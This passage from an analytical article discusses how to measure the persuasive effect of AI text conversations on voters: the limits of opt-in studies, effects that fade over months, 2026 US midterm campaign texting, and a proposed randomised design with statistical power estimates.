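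Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their participants chose to take part, many in several sessions, and that people who wouldn't opt into such conversations may respond differently. As partial reassurance, they report that the AI's advantage held in people's first session and was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. But everyone in those subgroups had opted in, so the subgroup results can't show how people who decline would respond.

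How often people have these conversations also matters, because the effects fade. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three studies again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation in the spring would have little effect on an autumn election, even among people who had it. Repeated conversations might have more, but a study of single conversations can't show whether the effects add up. Opposing campaigns may also use the same technology, which would cancel out some of the effects.

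Both readings of forced exposure are right about what was measured, but it is a mistake to treat the effect on paid participants as an estimate of present influence, or low engagement with political texts as a permanent limit on what a persuasive AI could do. The effect under forced exposure also isn't an upper limit on the effect among willing users, as the experiment on emotional support shows for people's ratings of a conversation.

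### Measuring the effect on people who reply to campaigns

The 2026 US midterm elections provided the kind of engagement that paid studies lack. In late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with AI text conversations, some of them to change voters' minds. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells such a service, said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond to its texts and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more, which would mean that 0.5 to 2 per cent of the people it texts have a long conversation. The firm's totals of 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages give about 1 per cent, but that rate is per message, and one person may get several.

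The way campaigns run these conversations suits late randomisation. A Republican strategist told Javaid that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone replies. A campaign could therefore send everyone the same first text and, when a voter replies, randomly assign her to an AI that argues for the candidate or one that only answers questions about how and where to vote. This would measure τ among unpaid people who reply to a real campaign, so multiplying τ by the reply rate would no longer require any assumption about how they differ from paid participants.

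Suppose 10,000 of 1.1 million voters reply, as in Wisconsin, and a fifth of them answer a later survey. The campaign would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 6 percentage points among those who replied. If it instead assigned all 1.1 million voters before the first text and surveyed a fifth of them, it could detect an average effect of about 0.6 points. To produce an effect that large, the AI would have to shift the people who replied by more than 60 points.

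To find the total effect of the texts, the campaign would also need a random group of voters whom it didn't text at all. It would have to compare everyone it texted with that whole group, because comparing only the non-repliers with it would repeat the selection error described earlier. Even with 220,000 survey answers, that comparison could miss a loss of 0.05 points among people who ignored the text, although a loss that small would cancel out the gain among those who replied.
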